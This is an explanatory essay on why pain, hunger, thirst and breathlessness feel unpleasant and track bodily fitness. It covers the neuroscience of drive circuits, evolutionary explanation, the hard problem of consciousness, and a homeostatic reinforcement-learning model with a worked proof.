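# Why pain, hunger and thirst track survival: felt drives, bodily fitness and the mind-body problem

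## What has to be explained

Pain, hunger, thirst and breathlessness are unpleasant, and they arise when injury or a shortage of food, water or air threatens an animal's body. Relief from them is mostly pleasant. Since the nineteenth century, biologists and philosophers have argued about this match between how a condition feels and what it does to the body, though it is so familiar that it hardly seems to need explaining.

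The American psychologist and philosopher William James gave the classic statement of the link between feeling and survival in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He listed starvation, suffocation, going without drink or sleep, working when exhausted, burns, wounds, inflammation and the effects of poison as disagreeable. He listed filling a hungry stomach, rest and sleep after fatigue, exercise after rest, and having a sound skin and unbroken bones as pleasant. Several items depend on the condition of the body at the time. Exertion, for example, is pleasant after rest but disagreeable when a person is exhausted.

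James called the pattern a law, though one with numerous exceptions, such as drunkenness. It can be called the feeling-fitness correlation. He also passed on an explanation he credited to Herbert Spencer and others, that natural selection would in the long run kill off any breed of animal that enjoyed what harmed it. James himself went further and argued that feelings must have effects. Spencer's explanation is nearly complete for behaviour, since an animal that seeks out suffocation dies. But enjoying a thing is different from seeking it, and the question of whether selection also explains the enjoyment has to be worded carefully.

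### Needs, drives and feelings

Homeostasis is the process that keeps bodily variables, such as temperature, water and blood gases, within the limits needed for survival. For example, when the blood becomes too concentrated, or its volume or pressure falls, the brain sets off several responses that bring it back towards normal. The kidneys retain more water, and the animal becomes thirsty and drinks (Zimmerman, Leib and Knight, 2017, *Neural circuits underlying thirst and fluid homeostasis*).

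Unlike the kidneys, thirst works through behaviour. A drive is an internal state that pushes an animal to meet a bodily need, whether or not the animal feels that state. Thirst is a drive because it gets a dehydrated mouse to find water. A felt drive is one that the animal consciously experiences. The everyday word "thirst" covers both the push towards water and the experience of being parched.

Fitness is expected success in passing on genes, and survival is one means to it. But what raises an animal's fitness doesn't always help it survive. For example, a mother making milk gives up water and energy that her own body could use, but this can raise her fitness by keeping her young alive.

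The central term for experience is phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. Having a toothache is such a state, but having type O blood presumably is not. The philosopher Thomas Nagel popularized the phrase "what it is like". In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), he warned that it refers to how things are for the subject, not to what an experience resembles. He thought that bats feel some versions of pain, fear and hunger, each with a specific character that humans cannot conceive.

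Valence is how good or bad a state is for the one in it. The valence of a felt state is its pleasantness or unpleasantness. For example, a burn hurts, and cool water soothes it. Philosophers disagree about whether there can be valence without feeling. Mikhalevich (2025) draws on the philosopher Peter Carruthers to describe the alternatives in *Consciousness at sea*. On a hedonic account, valence is a quality of experience itself, so an unconscious state cannot have it. On a representational account, valence is a representation in the nervous system of how good or bad something is for the organism, and this representation could function without any feeling.

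### How a mechanism works and why it exists

"Why do animals get thirsty?" has two kinds of answer, which biologists usually distinguish as proximate and ultimate causes. Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, made this distinction famous in 1961. A proximate cause is part of how the mechanism works now. An ultimate cause is historical and explains why organisms have this mechanism rather than another, often by showing why natural selection kept it. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) explains the difference with Mayr's own example, bird migration. How birds time their journeys and find their way is proximate, while the advantage that migration gave their ancestors is ultimate. A full account needs both. Mayr thought that biologists had fought many heated arguments because one side was giving a proximate cause and the other an ultimate cause.

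The same division applies to explanations of fever. In Nesse's (2018) *Tinbergen's four questions*, a proximate explanation describes the mechanisms that detect the relevant cues and adjust body temperature, and how those mechanisms develop in the individual. An evolutionary explanation describes the advantage of being able to develop a fever and the history of those mechanisms. Mayr himself later recommended "evolutionary" in place of "ultimate", which has misleading associations.

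An ultimate explanation does not require the animal to aim at survival. One of Mayr's examples was a warbler that set off south from his porch in New Hampshire on the night of August 25th. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* interprets Mayr as answering that the bird left because ancestors with the same heritable behaviour had reproduced successfully, which does not require the warbler to have had any goal, let alone fitness. By the same reasoning, a thirsty animal needs only its thirst, not a notion of dehydration or death.

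Laland and colleagues argue that the distinction suits migration, because migrating does not change the seasons, but works less well where a trait alters the conditions that select for it. Earthworms, for instance, change the structure and chemistry of their soil, and the changed soil then affects selection on the organs that regulate their water balance. Thirst looks more like migration, since an animal on dry land keeps losing water whether or not it has a drive to replace it.

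The word "function" is troublesome here because people use it in two senses. Mikhalevich distinguishes the role a state plays in an animal's behaviour during its lifetime from the contribution the state made to fitness in the past. Someone who says that the unpleasantness of thirst has a function may mean either, and evidence for the first is at best indirect evidence for the second.

### Four questions about thirst

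A mouse that has gone a day without water will look for some and drink. One can ask four different things about this.

1. Why does the drive arise when water is short?
2. Why does it lead to drinking?
3. Why does the state that leads to drinking feel unpleasant?
4. Why does it feel like anything?

Physiology and evolutionary theory together explain why the drive to drink arises when it does. Certain neurons in the lamina terminalis, a group of three small structures deep in the forebrain, fire faster as the fluid around them becomes more concentrated. In 2017 Zimmerman and colleagues still listed the identity of the molecular sensor as an open question. The experiments in *TMEM63B channel is the osmosensor required for thirst drive of interoceptive neurons* (2024) identified one, an ion channel in the membrane of the thirst neurons. Deleting the channel in these neurons impaired the drinking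 that concentrated blood normally provokes, and restoring it brought back the appetite for water. The evolutionary explanation is that an animal whose drive rose with its need for water would, on average, have lived longer and left more offspring than one whose drive did not.

Mechanism and history also explain why thirst leads to drinking rather than to sleep or flight. Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues (2017), in *The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement*, found that thirst neurons promote drinking by drive reduction, meaning that drinking lowers a state that the animal acts to end. Another group used light to switch on thirst neurons in mice that had already drunk their fill. According to Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst*, the mice pressed a lever to get water, and the researchers could also train mice to press a lever just to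 turn off the stimulation.

Researchers are still working out parts of the mechanism. Drinking quenches thirst long before the body has absorbed the water, and Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, traced this to learning. When animals drank without rehydrating, water passing through the mouth quietened their thirst neurons for tens of minutes, but the effect faded with repetition. Findings like this revise the details of how thirst starts and stops drinking without casting doubt on the kind of explanation needed.

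The lever-pressing shows that mice will work to end the state produced by stimulating their thirst neurons, but the experiment does not measure whether that state feels bad to them. William Allen, one of the researchers who stimulated the neurons, said that animals drink in order to "feel less bad", which is a natural inference but goes further than the result. Similarly, *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) reported that mice avoided the activation of hunger neurons and concluded that the activity of these neurons has negative valence. "Negative valence" there describes what the mice avoid, and the experiment does not measure whether it feels bad to them.

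If mice do feel their thirst, we still have to explain why the feeling is unpleasant. We can at least describe a state that would send an animal to water just as reliably but feel neutral or even delightful. Selection explains the unpleasantness only if the unpleasantness itself made some difference, and showing that selection favoured the state does not establish that. Mikhalevich makes a parallel point about consciousness with an imaginary case. If some quirk of development made all feathers blue, every wing would be blue, but the blueness would play no part in flight. Likewise, the behaviour of thirsty mice leaves open the possibility that unpleasantness plays no part in their avoidance.

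Why thirst feels like anything is part of the hard problem, the question of why experience accompanies any physical process. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, contrasted it with the easy problems, such as how a system discriminates stimuli, controls its behaviour or reports on its own states. These are easy only in the sense that researchers know a solution would be a mechanism that does the job. How thirst arises and how it affects drinking are both easy problems in this sense. Chalmers used the gene as a comparison. Someone who accepts the whole account of how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how DNA is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". It seems to be no such mistake to ask why an animal feels parched, even after accepting a whole account of how its brain registers dehydration and produces drinking.

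The forebrain structures that make an animal thirsty also cause its kidneys to retain water, but nobody feels their kidneys doing so. A theory might well identify what separates the two responses. Perhaps thirst signals reach many other brain systems, including those that plan actions, while the signals to the kidneys do not. Chalmers considered a theory of this general kind, on which the contents of consciousness are whatever information the brain makes widely available, and replied that it leaves open why wide availability should give rise to experience.

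Biology explains why thirst comes when the body is short of water and why it makes animals drink. The dispute is about why thirst is unpleasant and why it involves any feeling. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, object to dividing the problems of consciousness into functional and phenomenal ones. They argue that the division already implies that experience has no functional basis, and they think that attention to the hard problem has drawn people away from testable proposals about how consciousness evolved. Chalmers, however, allowed that experience may turn out to play an important role in cognition. He claimed that describing this role would not by itself explain the experience. The disagreement is therefore more about how much we would explain by finding out what feelings do than about whether they do anything.

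The explanation also depends on how experience relates to the physical world. Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain causes experiences but experiences have no physical effects. The Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley, whom James quotes, compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam-whistle, which accompanies the work of the engine without influencing it. Physicalism is the view that everything, including experience, is physical. On one version, the unpleasantness of thirst is a brain state and has whatever effects that state has. Interactionism is the view that experiences are not physical but do cause physical events. On this view, the nonphysical unpleasantness of thirst helps make the animal seek water.

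## How the body turns a need into a drive

A drive starts with cells that respond to something measurable, such as the concentration of the blood, a hormone from fat tissue, the acidity that carbon dioxide produces, or heat and pressure in the skin. These signals are proxies for fitness that worked in the conditions in which the animal's ancestors lived, since no cell responds to starvation or the risk of death as such. The body then usually makes adjustments the animal doesn't feel while also pushing it to act.

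### Thirst and the kidneys

The main sensors for thirst are in the subfornical organ and the organum vasculosum, two of the three structures in the lamina terminalis. In most of the brain, the blood–brain barrier, a layer of tightly joined cells, keeps many substances in the blood away from neurons. These two structures lack the barrier, so their neurons can respond directly to what is in the blood.

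In *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016) recorded from one class of neurons in the subfornical organ of awake mice, using a protein that glows when the neurons are active. Salt injections made the neurons more active, and stronger solutions had larger effects. Mannitol, a sugar alcohol, had a similar effect at the same osmotic strength, so the neurons respond to the total concentration of dissolved particles rather than to sodium. Falls in blood volume or pressure also activated them, but through the hormone angiotensin. Drugs that block angiotensin abolished those responses and left the response to salt intact.

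Signals leave these structures by two routes, which Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023) describe in *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ*. One leads to the insular and cingulate cortex and evokes thirst. The other leads to the hypothalamus, where certain neurons release the hormone vasopressin. It travels in the blood to the kidneys and makes them excrete less water, as Yang, Wang and Oka (2021) explain in *Predicting changes in osmolality*.

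It is natural to say that thirst and the kidneys' response share a goal. What this means, exactly, is that they regulate the same variable. A process regulates a variable if a departure from the normal range changes the process, and the change tends to shrink the departure. The variable here is the concentration of the blood, which depends on how much water the body holds:

change in body water = water taken in − water lost in urine − water lost by other routes

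Vasopressin reduces water loss in urine, and drinking increases water intake. Both lower the blood's solute concentration when it is too high. This definition of a goal doesn't require either process to represent the goal or to be felt, so a felt drive and an unfelt bodily process can share a goal in the full sense.

The kidneys can only slow a water shortage, because they have to pass some urine to remove waste and cannot stop water leaving through the skin and breath. Ending the shortage requires taking in water. Drinking can also usually make up for water that the kidneys fail to retain. People who make too little vasopressin, a condition long known as diabetes insipidus, pass many litres of dilute urine a day, yet their blood usually stays close to its normal concentration as long as they can feel thirst and have enough to drink.

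Both responses also change before the blood does. When Zimmerman and colleagues gave water to mice that had gone without it overnight, activity in the thirst neurons began to fall at the first lick and was low within a minute. Five minutes after mice regained access to water, their blood was still as concentrated as before. The mice stopped drinking when the neurons' activity returned to baseline. To test whether this fall in activity could explain why the mice stopped, the team used light to silence the neurons in dehydrated mice. The mice did not drink while the light was on, and took their first lick on average 113 seconds after it went off. Earlier experiments, which destroyed the whole subfornical organ, had been harder to interpret because the organ also contains neurons that suppress thirst.

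Vasopressin neurons behave in much the same way. According to Neuroscience News' *Neurons Anticipate Body's Response to Food and Water* (2016), eating raised their activity in mice within seconds and drinking lowered it. Vasopressin neurons and thirst neurons help regulate the same variable, but they don't always respond to the same signals. Cues that predicted water quietened the vasopressin neurons, whereas Zimmerman and colleagues found that neither the sight of water nor a trained cue quietened the thirst neurons. An animal whose thirst faded at the sight of water would have less drive to drink.

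The thirst neurons seem to respond to water in the mouth rather than to licking alone, since several hundred licks at an empty bottle had no effect on them. Salty water quietened them at first, but the effect reversed after about a minute, presumably once sensors further down the gut had registered the salt. A piece of cold, dry metal in the mouth also quietened them, which may be why sucking ice relieves thirst. Liu and colleagues showed that this early relief is learned. They found that it was proportional to the amount of water the animal drank, and that experience with strong salt solutions could change the response. So the activity of the thirst neurons reflects both the body's present water balance and the brain's forecast of it. If felt thirst follows this activity, people feel relief when the brain predicts that the need will be met, some time before it is.

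### Hunger

The best-studied hunger neurons form a small group in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus. Researchers call them AgRP neurons, after agouti-related peptide, one of the substances they release. Insulin and leptin, a hormone from fat tissue, inhibit these neurons. During a fast both hormones fall and the neurons become more active. Ghrelin, which the stomach releases when it is empty, excites them. As with thirst, the body also makes adjustments that a person doesn't feel. The liver releases stored glucose, and fat tissue releases fatty acids.

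Adult mice stop eating and starve to death if researchers destroy their AgRP neurons. But the review *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that destroying the same neurons in newborn mice has little effect on feeding. This is probably because a young brain can still develop another way to control feeding. AgRP neurons are therefore the normal route from an energy shortage to eating, but not the only possible one.

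*Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* reports that mice avoid the activation of hunger neurons and come to prefer flavours and places associated with inhibiting those neurons. Mice also learned to avoid cues associated with the activation of thirst neurons. On this account, hunger gets an animal to eat by acting as an unpleasant teaching signal, and the animal learns to value whatever turns it off.

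AgRP neurons fall quiet when a hungry mouse detects food, before it has eaten any, so their continued firing can hardly be what keeps it eating. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* starts from this problem. The experimenters stimulated the neurons before food was available and then stopped. The mice still developed a preference for foods that followed the stimulation, and a single pairing was enough to make them overeat the food later. The researchers concluded that the lasting effect of AgRP activity is to make food more rewarding.

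The review *Obesity* calls the matter controversial and suggests that the neurons' activity may be aversive when food is absent and rewarding when it is present. This seems plausible, since one set of experiments tested the activity's effects while it lasted and the other tested its effects afterward.

That last remark is based on human experience, but animal experiments measure valence only through behaviour. "Aversive" and "rewarding" therefore refer here to what the mice avoided or came to prefer.

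### Breathlessness

The body's cells constantly produce carbon dioxide, which forms carbonic acid in the blood. Neurons near the lower surface of the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, respond to the acidity. The carotid bodies, small clusters of cells beside the main arteries of the neck, respond to falling oxygen and to carbon dioxide. When either group of cells responds, the brainstem makes breathing faster and deeper, which removes carbon dioxide and brings in oxygen.

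People usually breathe without feeling a need for air. The feeling arises mainly when too little air reaches the lungs to match the brainstem's drive to breathe, as when someone holds their breath or has a blocked airway. Carbon dioxide then builds up, and the urge grows until the person has to breathe.

A buildup of carbon dioxide is a good example of a proxy for lack of oxygen, the urgent danger in suffocation. In ordinary air the two go together, because the same breaths that bring in oxygen carry carbon dioxide away.

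Breathlessness also differs from thirst in how the automatic process and the felt drive meet the need. When the body is short of water, the kidneys conserve it automatically, while the felt drive goes with drinking. Breathing serves both the automatic process and the felt drive, but the felt drive also accompanies a wider range of actions, such as a swimmer heading for the surface or a person in a smoky room looking for the door. These actions regulate the same variable that the brainstem has been regulating unnoticed, and they have to work within minutes, whereas thirst allows days and hunger weeks.

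### Pain

Pain starts with nociceptors, sensory neurons that respond to pressure, heat or chemicals intense enough to damage tissue. They don't monitor a single variable with a normal range. They send signals to the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter, where a network of other neurons processes the signals before passing them on.

When a hand touches a hot pan, neurons in the spinal cord activate the muscles that pull it away. This withdrawal reflex needs no signal from the cortex. The rest of the response takes longer, partly because some nerve fibres conduct slowly. Some nociceptors have fibres with a thin coat of myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up nerve signals, and conduct at several metres per second or more. Others have no myelin and conduct at about one metre per second. A burn therefore often causes a sharp pain first and a dull, spreading one a moment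 later, when the hand has already moved.

Signals travel from the spinal cord to the brain along several tracts. In *Pain Perception and Modulation*, van Strien and Hollmann (2025) describe the classical division between these pathways. One system, running through the thalamus to the somatosensory cortex, mainly processes where the injury is and what kind of stimulus caused it. Others process how bad it is. An important relay in these other systems is the parabrachial complex, a cluster of brainstem neurons that acts as a general alarm for threats. It connects directly to the central amygdala and the brain's reward system, and indirectly to the insula.

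This division is too simple, as van Strien and Hollmann acknowledge. The pathways are heavily interconnected, no brain region processes only pain, and people often continue to feel pain after substantial damage to areas that the classical model treats as central. Pathways that run down from the brainstem can also strengthen or weaken the signals in the spinal cord, which is how stress can dull pain.

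Researchers also distinguish nociception from pain. Nociception is the nervous system's processing of danger signals, and it often happens without awareness, as when a person shifts posture to protect a joint. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with tissue damage or resembles one that is. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone with a phantom limb feels pain where there is no limb to injure. The word "pain" therefore always refers to an experience, whereas "thirst" in everyday use can also mean just the drive to drink. Experiments on mice record nociception and protective behaviour, from which researchers infer pain.

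The reflex and the pain share a function more loosely than thirst and the kidneys do. Both limit tissue damage, but the reflex does so immediately by getting the hand off the pan, while the slower pain goes with nursing the burn for days and being careful near the stove.

### The same stimulus, pleasant or unpleasant

Needs change how things feel as well as how an animal behaves. In 1971 the French physiologist Michel Cabanac coined the term alliesthesia for the way a stimulus can become pleasant or unpleasant as the state of the body changes. Cool water on the hand is pleasant to someone who is overheated but unpleasant to someone who is chilled. A sweet drink that tastes good to a hungry person becomes cloying after they have consumed a lot of sugar. Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, uses Cabanac's finding to argue that pleasantness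 belongs largely to the body rather than to the stimulus. Cabanac's subjects were people who could report what they felt, so alliesthesia is evidence about felt valence in a way that a mouse's choices are not.

In animals, a shortage of sodium produces an innate appetite for salt. The review *Parallels and Overlap* notes that animals that have never encountered a strong salt solution take to it as soon as they run short of sodium. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, asked whether a shortage would also change an animal's response to a cue that had only ever predicted something disgusting.

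The experimenters squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into rats' mouths through a tube, because rats will not normally drink it. Before each squirt, a particular metal lever appeared with a sound. A second lever was followed by sugar solution and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that mimic the brain signals of sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers without any solution.

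The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever. No rat had yet tasted the salt while low on sodium, so they could not have learned that it was now good. The attraction weakened once their sodium was back to normal.

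Later on the test day, the rats received the salt itself. Rats lick their lips and paws at sweet tastes and gape at disgusting ones. They licked 40 times as often in response to the salt as before, and their disgust reactions fell to less than half. Given free access to a weaker salt solution overnight, they drank about 21 millilitres, compared with less than 3 normally. This looks very much like alliesthesia, although the evidence here is the rats' facial reactions, whereas Cabanac used spoken reports. Robinson and Berridge put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean these reactions.

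The result shows that the brain can immediately combine an old memory with a new need, but some kinds of behaviour may adjust more slowly. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the finding with experiments on incentive learning that seem to contradict it. In the standard version, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food while well fed does not press harder when first tested hungry, unless it has previously eaten that food while hungry. One possible explanation is that a need immediately changes how strongly a cue attracts the animal, while an action learned to obtain an outcome may change only after the animal has experienced that outcome in the same state of need. If so, pleasure in eating may affect human behaviour partly by updating how much a person thinks a food is worth.

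### When needs compete

An animal that is both hungry and injured cannot search for food and lie still to heal at the same time. In 2018 Alhadeff, Betley and colleagues found that hungry mice responded normally to acute pain but much less to inflammatory pain. A common test for both kinds of pain is an injection of formalin into the paw, which causes a short first phase of licking and then a longer second phase as inflammation sets in.

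The team then activated different groups of AgRP neurons in turn. According to Neuroscience News' *Being Hungry Turns Off Perception of Chronic Pain*, activating only about 300 neurons that connect to the parabrachial nucleus was enough to suppress the inflammatory pain. These neurons suppress it by releasing the signalling molecule neuropeptide Y. The pattern makes biological sense because a starving animal still has to pull its foot off a hot surface, but it can put off tending a sore paw until it has eaten.

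Hunger probably doesn't fully explain the reduction in pain, though. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *The analgesic effect of refeeding on acute and chronic inflammatory pain*, confirmed that a 24-hour fast reduced only the second phase of the formalin response, but they also saw this reduction in mice that had been eating again for two hours. Since eating quietens AgRP neurons, some other mechanism must contribute in the refed mice.

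In 2025 Betley, Nitsan Goldstein and colleagues described neurons in the parabrachial nucleus that carry a receptor for neuropeptide Y. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reported that these cells kept firing steadily during lasting pain, even after its outward signs had faded. Thirst and fear reduced lasting pain, as hunger did. The cells were scattered among many other types, although the researchers had expected a distinct cluster. Betley thinks their steady activity may encode the lasting pain that people feel after surgery or an accident, but this is still an extrapolation from mice.

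In *Parabrachial Ntsr1 neurons modulate food intake and anxiety* (July 2026), Pauli, Park and colleagues found that influence also runs in the other direction, from aversive signals to feeding. Aversive stimuli activate a group of parabrachial neurons, and stimulating these neurons makes mice eat less and behave more anxiously. The neurons may help a mouse hold off feeding in a dangerous place. *Parabrachial bombesin receptor subtype 3 neurons facilitate heat hypersensitivity in persistent pain*, from the same month, describes neurons that hardly respond to heat in healthy mice but respond strongly after inflammation or nerve injury. This supports the idea that lasting pain has partly separate mechanisms from the pain of a new injury, which would explain how hunger can reduce lasting pain without making the animal careless about new injuries.

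Balduzzi found the same priority in a mathematical model of a body with an energy reserve, tissue that could be damaged, and receptors. When the reserve could adjust the strength of the receptors' signals, and the model learned to keep itself going, it learned to turn pain down as energy ran low. This supports the view that the arrangement helps a body stay alive. It is weaker evidence about feeling, because the model only implements Balduzzi's hypothesis about what valence is.

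### Do felt drives have special nerve fibres?

All these circuits combine felt and unfelt responses. In *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (2025), Jacques Singer and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose that the physical difference between the two lies in the interoceptive system, the nerves that carry signals from inside the body. Their proposal mixes well-established anatomy with conjecture.

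The anatomy is well established. The vagus nerve connects the brain with the heart, lungs, gut and other organs, and about 80% of its fibres carry signals towards the brain. In mammals, about 80% of its fibres have no insulating myelin and the rest have little. These fibres are packed together in bundles and are more exposed to surrounding chemicals than well-insulated fibres. Brain structures such as the subfornical organ are exposed to chemicals in the blood. Experiments have also shown that several substances, including serotonin, act on the vagus nerve outside ordinary synapses, the specialized junctions between neurons, though Singer and Damasio say few studies have examined this in detail.

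Singer and Damasio's first conjecture is that these nerves signal largely in an analogue way, with continuous variation, while the nerves for vision, movement and language work more like digital circuits. The analogue signalling would depend partly on ephaptic coupling, in which the electric field around one fibre directly affects its neighbours. Researchers have demonstrated ephaptic coupling elsewhere in the nervous system, but Singer and Damasio acknowledge that nobody has yet confirmed it in the interoceptive system. The difference between the two kinds of nerve is one of degree, since unmyelinated fibres also fire all-or-nothing impulses.

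The second, much bolder conjecture is that signals from the body and nerves mingle so closely in this system that they produce feelings, which are conscious from the start and are the basis for the rest of consciousness. In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, Damasio and Damasio (2024) had already named this mingling as the main feature responsible for feelings such as hunger and thirst, though they presented this as their judgement rather than as an experimental result.

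Exposed neurons and uninsulated fibres cannot be enough to make a process felt, because they also serve processes that people don't feel. Singer and Damasio give the subfornical organ, which is involved in thirst, as an example of a place where blood and neurons meet. But they describe it as signalling the hypothalamus to regulate the kidneys, which nobody feels. The vagus nerve likewise carries signals about blood pressure that people are normally unaware of. Exposed neurons and uninsulated fibres might still be necessary for feeling, or the difference might depend on where the signals go next. Testing the proposal would mean comparing felt and unfelt signals that travel in the same type of fibre, and looking for a difference in how they interact with the body.

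## Why selection produces drives that follow fitness

An animal can't sense its own fitness. Nothing in its blood or surroundings shows how many young it will leave or whether they will breed in turn, and it is usually dead by the time the outcome is settled. Trial and error can't make up for this, because an animal can learn only from mistakes it survives, such as eating a plant that makes it sick.

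Selection can tie drives to fitness. Mice whose drive to drink rises with the concentration of their blood tend to leave more young than mice whose drive follows, say, the time of day. Most of the young inherit their parents' wiring, so after enough generations nearly all the mice have a drive that follows blood concentration. Blood concentration then serves as a proxy for fitness, although the mice never compare the two. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) write in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that evolved rewards "convert distal pressures on fitness into proximal pressures on immediate behavior".

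### Survival is not the final goal

Thirst and the kidneys regulate the same variable. Thirst and breathlessness serve mainly to keep the body alive, but not all drives do, because selection favours whatever passes on genes and favours survival only so far as it helps with that.

Suppose that 90% of cautious animals live long enough to breed, and those that do raise two young, while only 60% of bold animals live that long, but those that do raise four. Cautious animals then raise 1.8 young on average and bold ones 2.4. If the young inherit their parents' temperament, boldness will spread, even though bold animals die sooner.

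Sexual desire is the clearest example. An animal that never mates doesn't die of it, and courtship uses energy and can attract predators, but the drive makes sense as a proxy for reproduction. Clark Hull, whose theory of motivation dominated psychology in the 1940s and 1950s, listed sex as a primary drive alongside hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Singh, Lewis and colleagues recount in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that Hull traced all of these to physiological deficits, or "tissue needs". That explanation fits hunger well, but an animal that doesn't mate lacks nothing it needs to stay alive.

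Parents also feed and defend their young at some risk to themselves. A drive to do so can spread because the young carry the parent's genes.

### Drive as distance, reward as relief

The best-known mathematical account of bodily drives is *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014). It combines Hull's idea that animals act to reduce their drives with reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number, and the designer usually decides what earns it, but Keramati and Gutkin derive it from the state of the body.

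They treat each regulated variable, such as body temperature or glucose, as one dimension of a space. The animal's present condition is a point in that space, and the set point, written h*, is the ideal condition. Drive is a measure of the distance between the two:

drive = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control how much large deviations count relative to small ones. The reward for an outcome, such as a mouthful of water, is the fall in drive that it brings:

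reward = drive before − drive after

With n and m both equal to 2, drive is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. Suppose an animal has a water deficit of 6 and an energy deficit of 8, in arbitrary units. Its drive is √(36 + 64) = 10. Drinking two units of water cuts the water deficit to 4 and the drive to √(16 + 64), or about 8.94, so the reward is about 1.06. The table compares this with three other cases.

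| Water deficit | Energy deficit | Drive before | Outcome | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 2 units of water | 8.94 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 2 units of food | 8.49 | 1.51 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 units of water | 8.25 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 units of water | 4 | 2 |

Food is more rewarding than water because the energy deficit is larger. Drinking punishes an animal with no water deficit because it takes the animal past its set point. This is a simple version of alliesthesia, in which the same water is good or bad depending on need. The last row shows that water is more rewarding to an animal that isn't also hungry. Keramati and Gutkin cite real cases in which one need weakens another motive, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

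The paper wrongly gives n = m = 1 as the Euclidean case. With both exponents at 1, the drive is the sum of the deficits, which would be 14 in the example. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, gives the correct exponents, n = m = 2.

The slip matters a little, because Keramati and Gutkin derive four patterns of behaviour on the condition that n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. The Euclidean case has n equal to m, so it falls just outside. Two of the patterns still hold there. Larger outcomes bring more reward, up to the set point, and unrelated needs reduce the reward. The other two, that a given outcome brings more reward as the deficit grows and that each extra unit brings less than the one before, hold only if some other need is also unmet. When the energy deficit is 8, raising the water deficit from 6 to 10 raises the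 reward for two units of water from 1.06 to 1.49. But when only water is lacking, the reward for two units is 2 whether the deficit is 6 or 60. With n = 4 and m = 2, which meets the condition, a lone deficit counts as its square, and the reward for the same drink is 20 at a deficit of 6 and 28 at a deficit of 8.

Diminishing returns make the model averse to risk. The simulated agent learned to prefer a steady supply of food to an erratic one with the same average. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals do the same because a large deviation, even a rare one, might kill them.

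### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

The theory's main result is a proof that an animal maximizing its reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided that it discounts future rewards, meaning it gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value, and a reward two steps away for 0.81.

The proof is short. Call the starting drive D₀ and the drives after each step D₁, D₂ and so on, until the animal reaches its set point and the drive is zero. The discounted sum of rewards is

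(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, once as the end of one step and once as the start of the next. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last bracket contains the discounted sum of the body's deviations. The animal can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so maximizing the total reward minimizes that sum.

If γ is 1, the last term vanishes and every route to the set point earns the same total, including routes that bring the animal close to death. In the example, the hungry and thirsty animal earns 2.79 from two units of food and two of water in either order if it doesn't discount. With a discount factor of 0.9, it earns 2.66 by taking the food first and 2.62 by taking the water first, so it starts with food, its larger deficit.

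Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals move away from their set point before any disturbance. In one experiment, rats received a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm themselves in advance. When Keramati and Gutkin modeled this experiment, their simulated agent learned the same response, because a small deviation before the alcohol prevented a larger one after it.

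The theory also explains how animals learn to avoid lethal states they have never been in. The simulated agents started with no knowledge and could step towards the set point or away from it. Each step away raised the drive, and this punishment made the agent less likely to repeat the step. One agent that started 30 units from its set point never strayed beyond 40 in a million trials. Because the drive rises gradually, an animal can learn to turn back well before it reaches a lethal state.

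The animal has to estimate even the fall in drive, because food and water take time to reach the blood. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it does so from taste and other sensations in the mouth. In an older experiment, thirsty birds quickly learned to peck a new key that delivered water to the mouth but showed no interest in a key that sent the same amount straight to the stomach, although water delivered by either route helped satisfy them. The proof assumes that the estimates are right on average. An animal that consistently overestimates how much a food reduces its drive will be drawn away from its set point.

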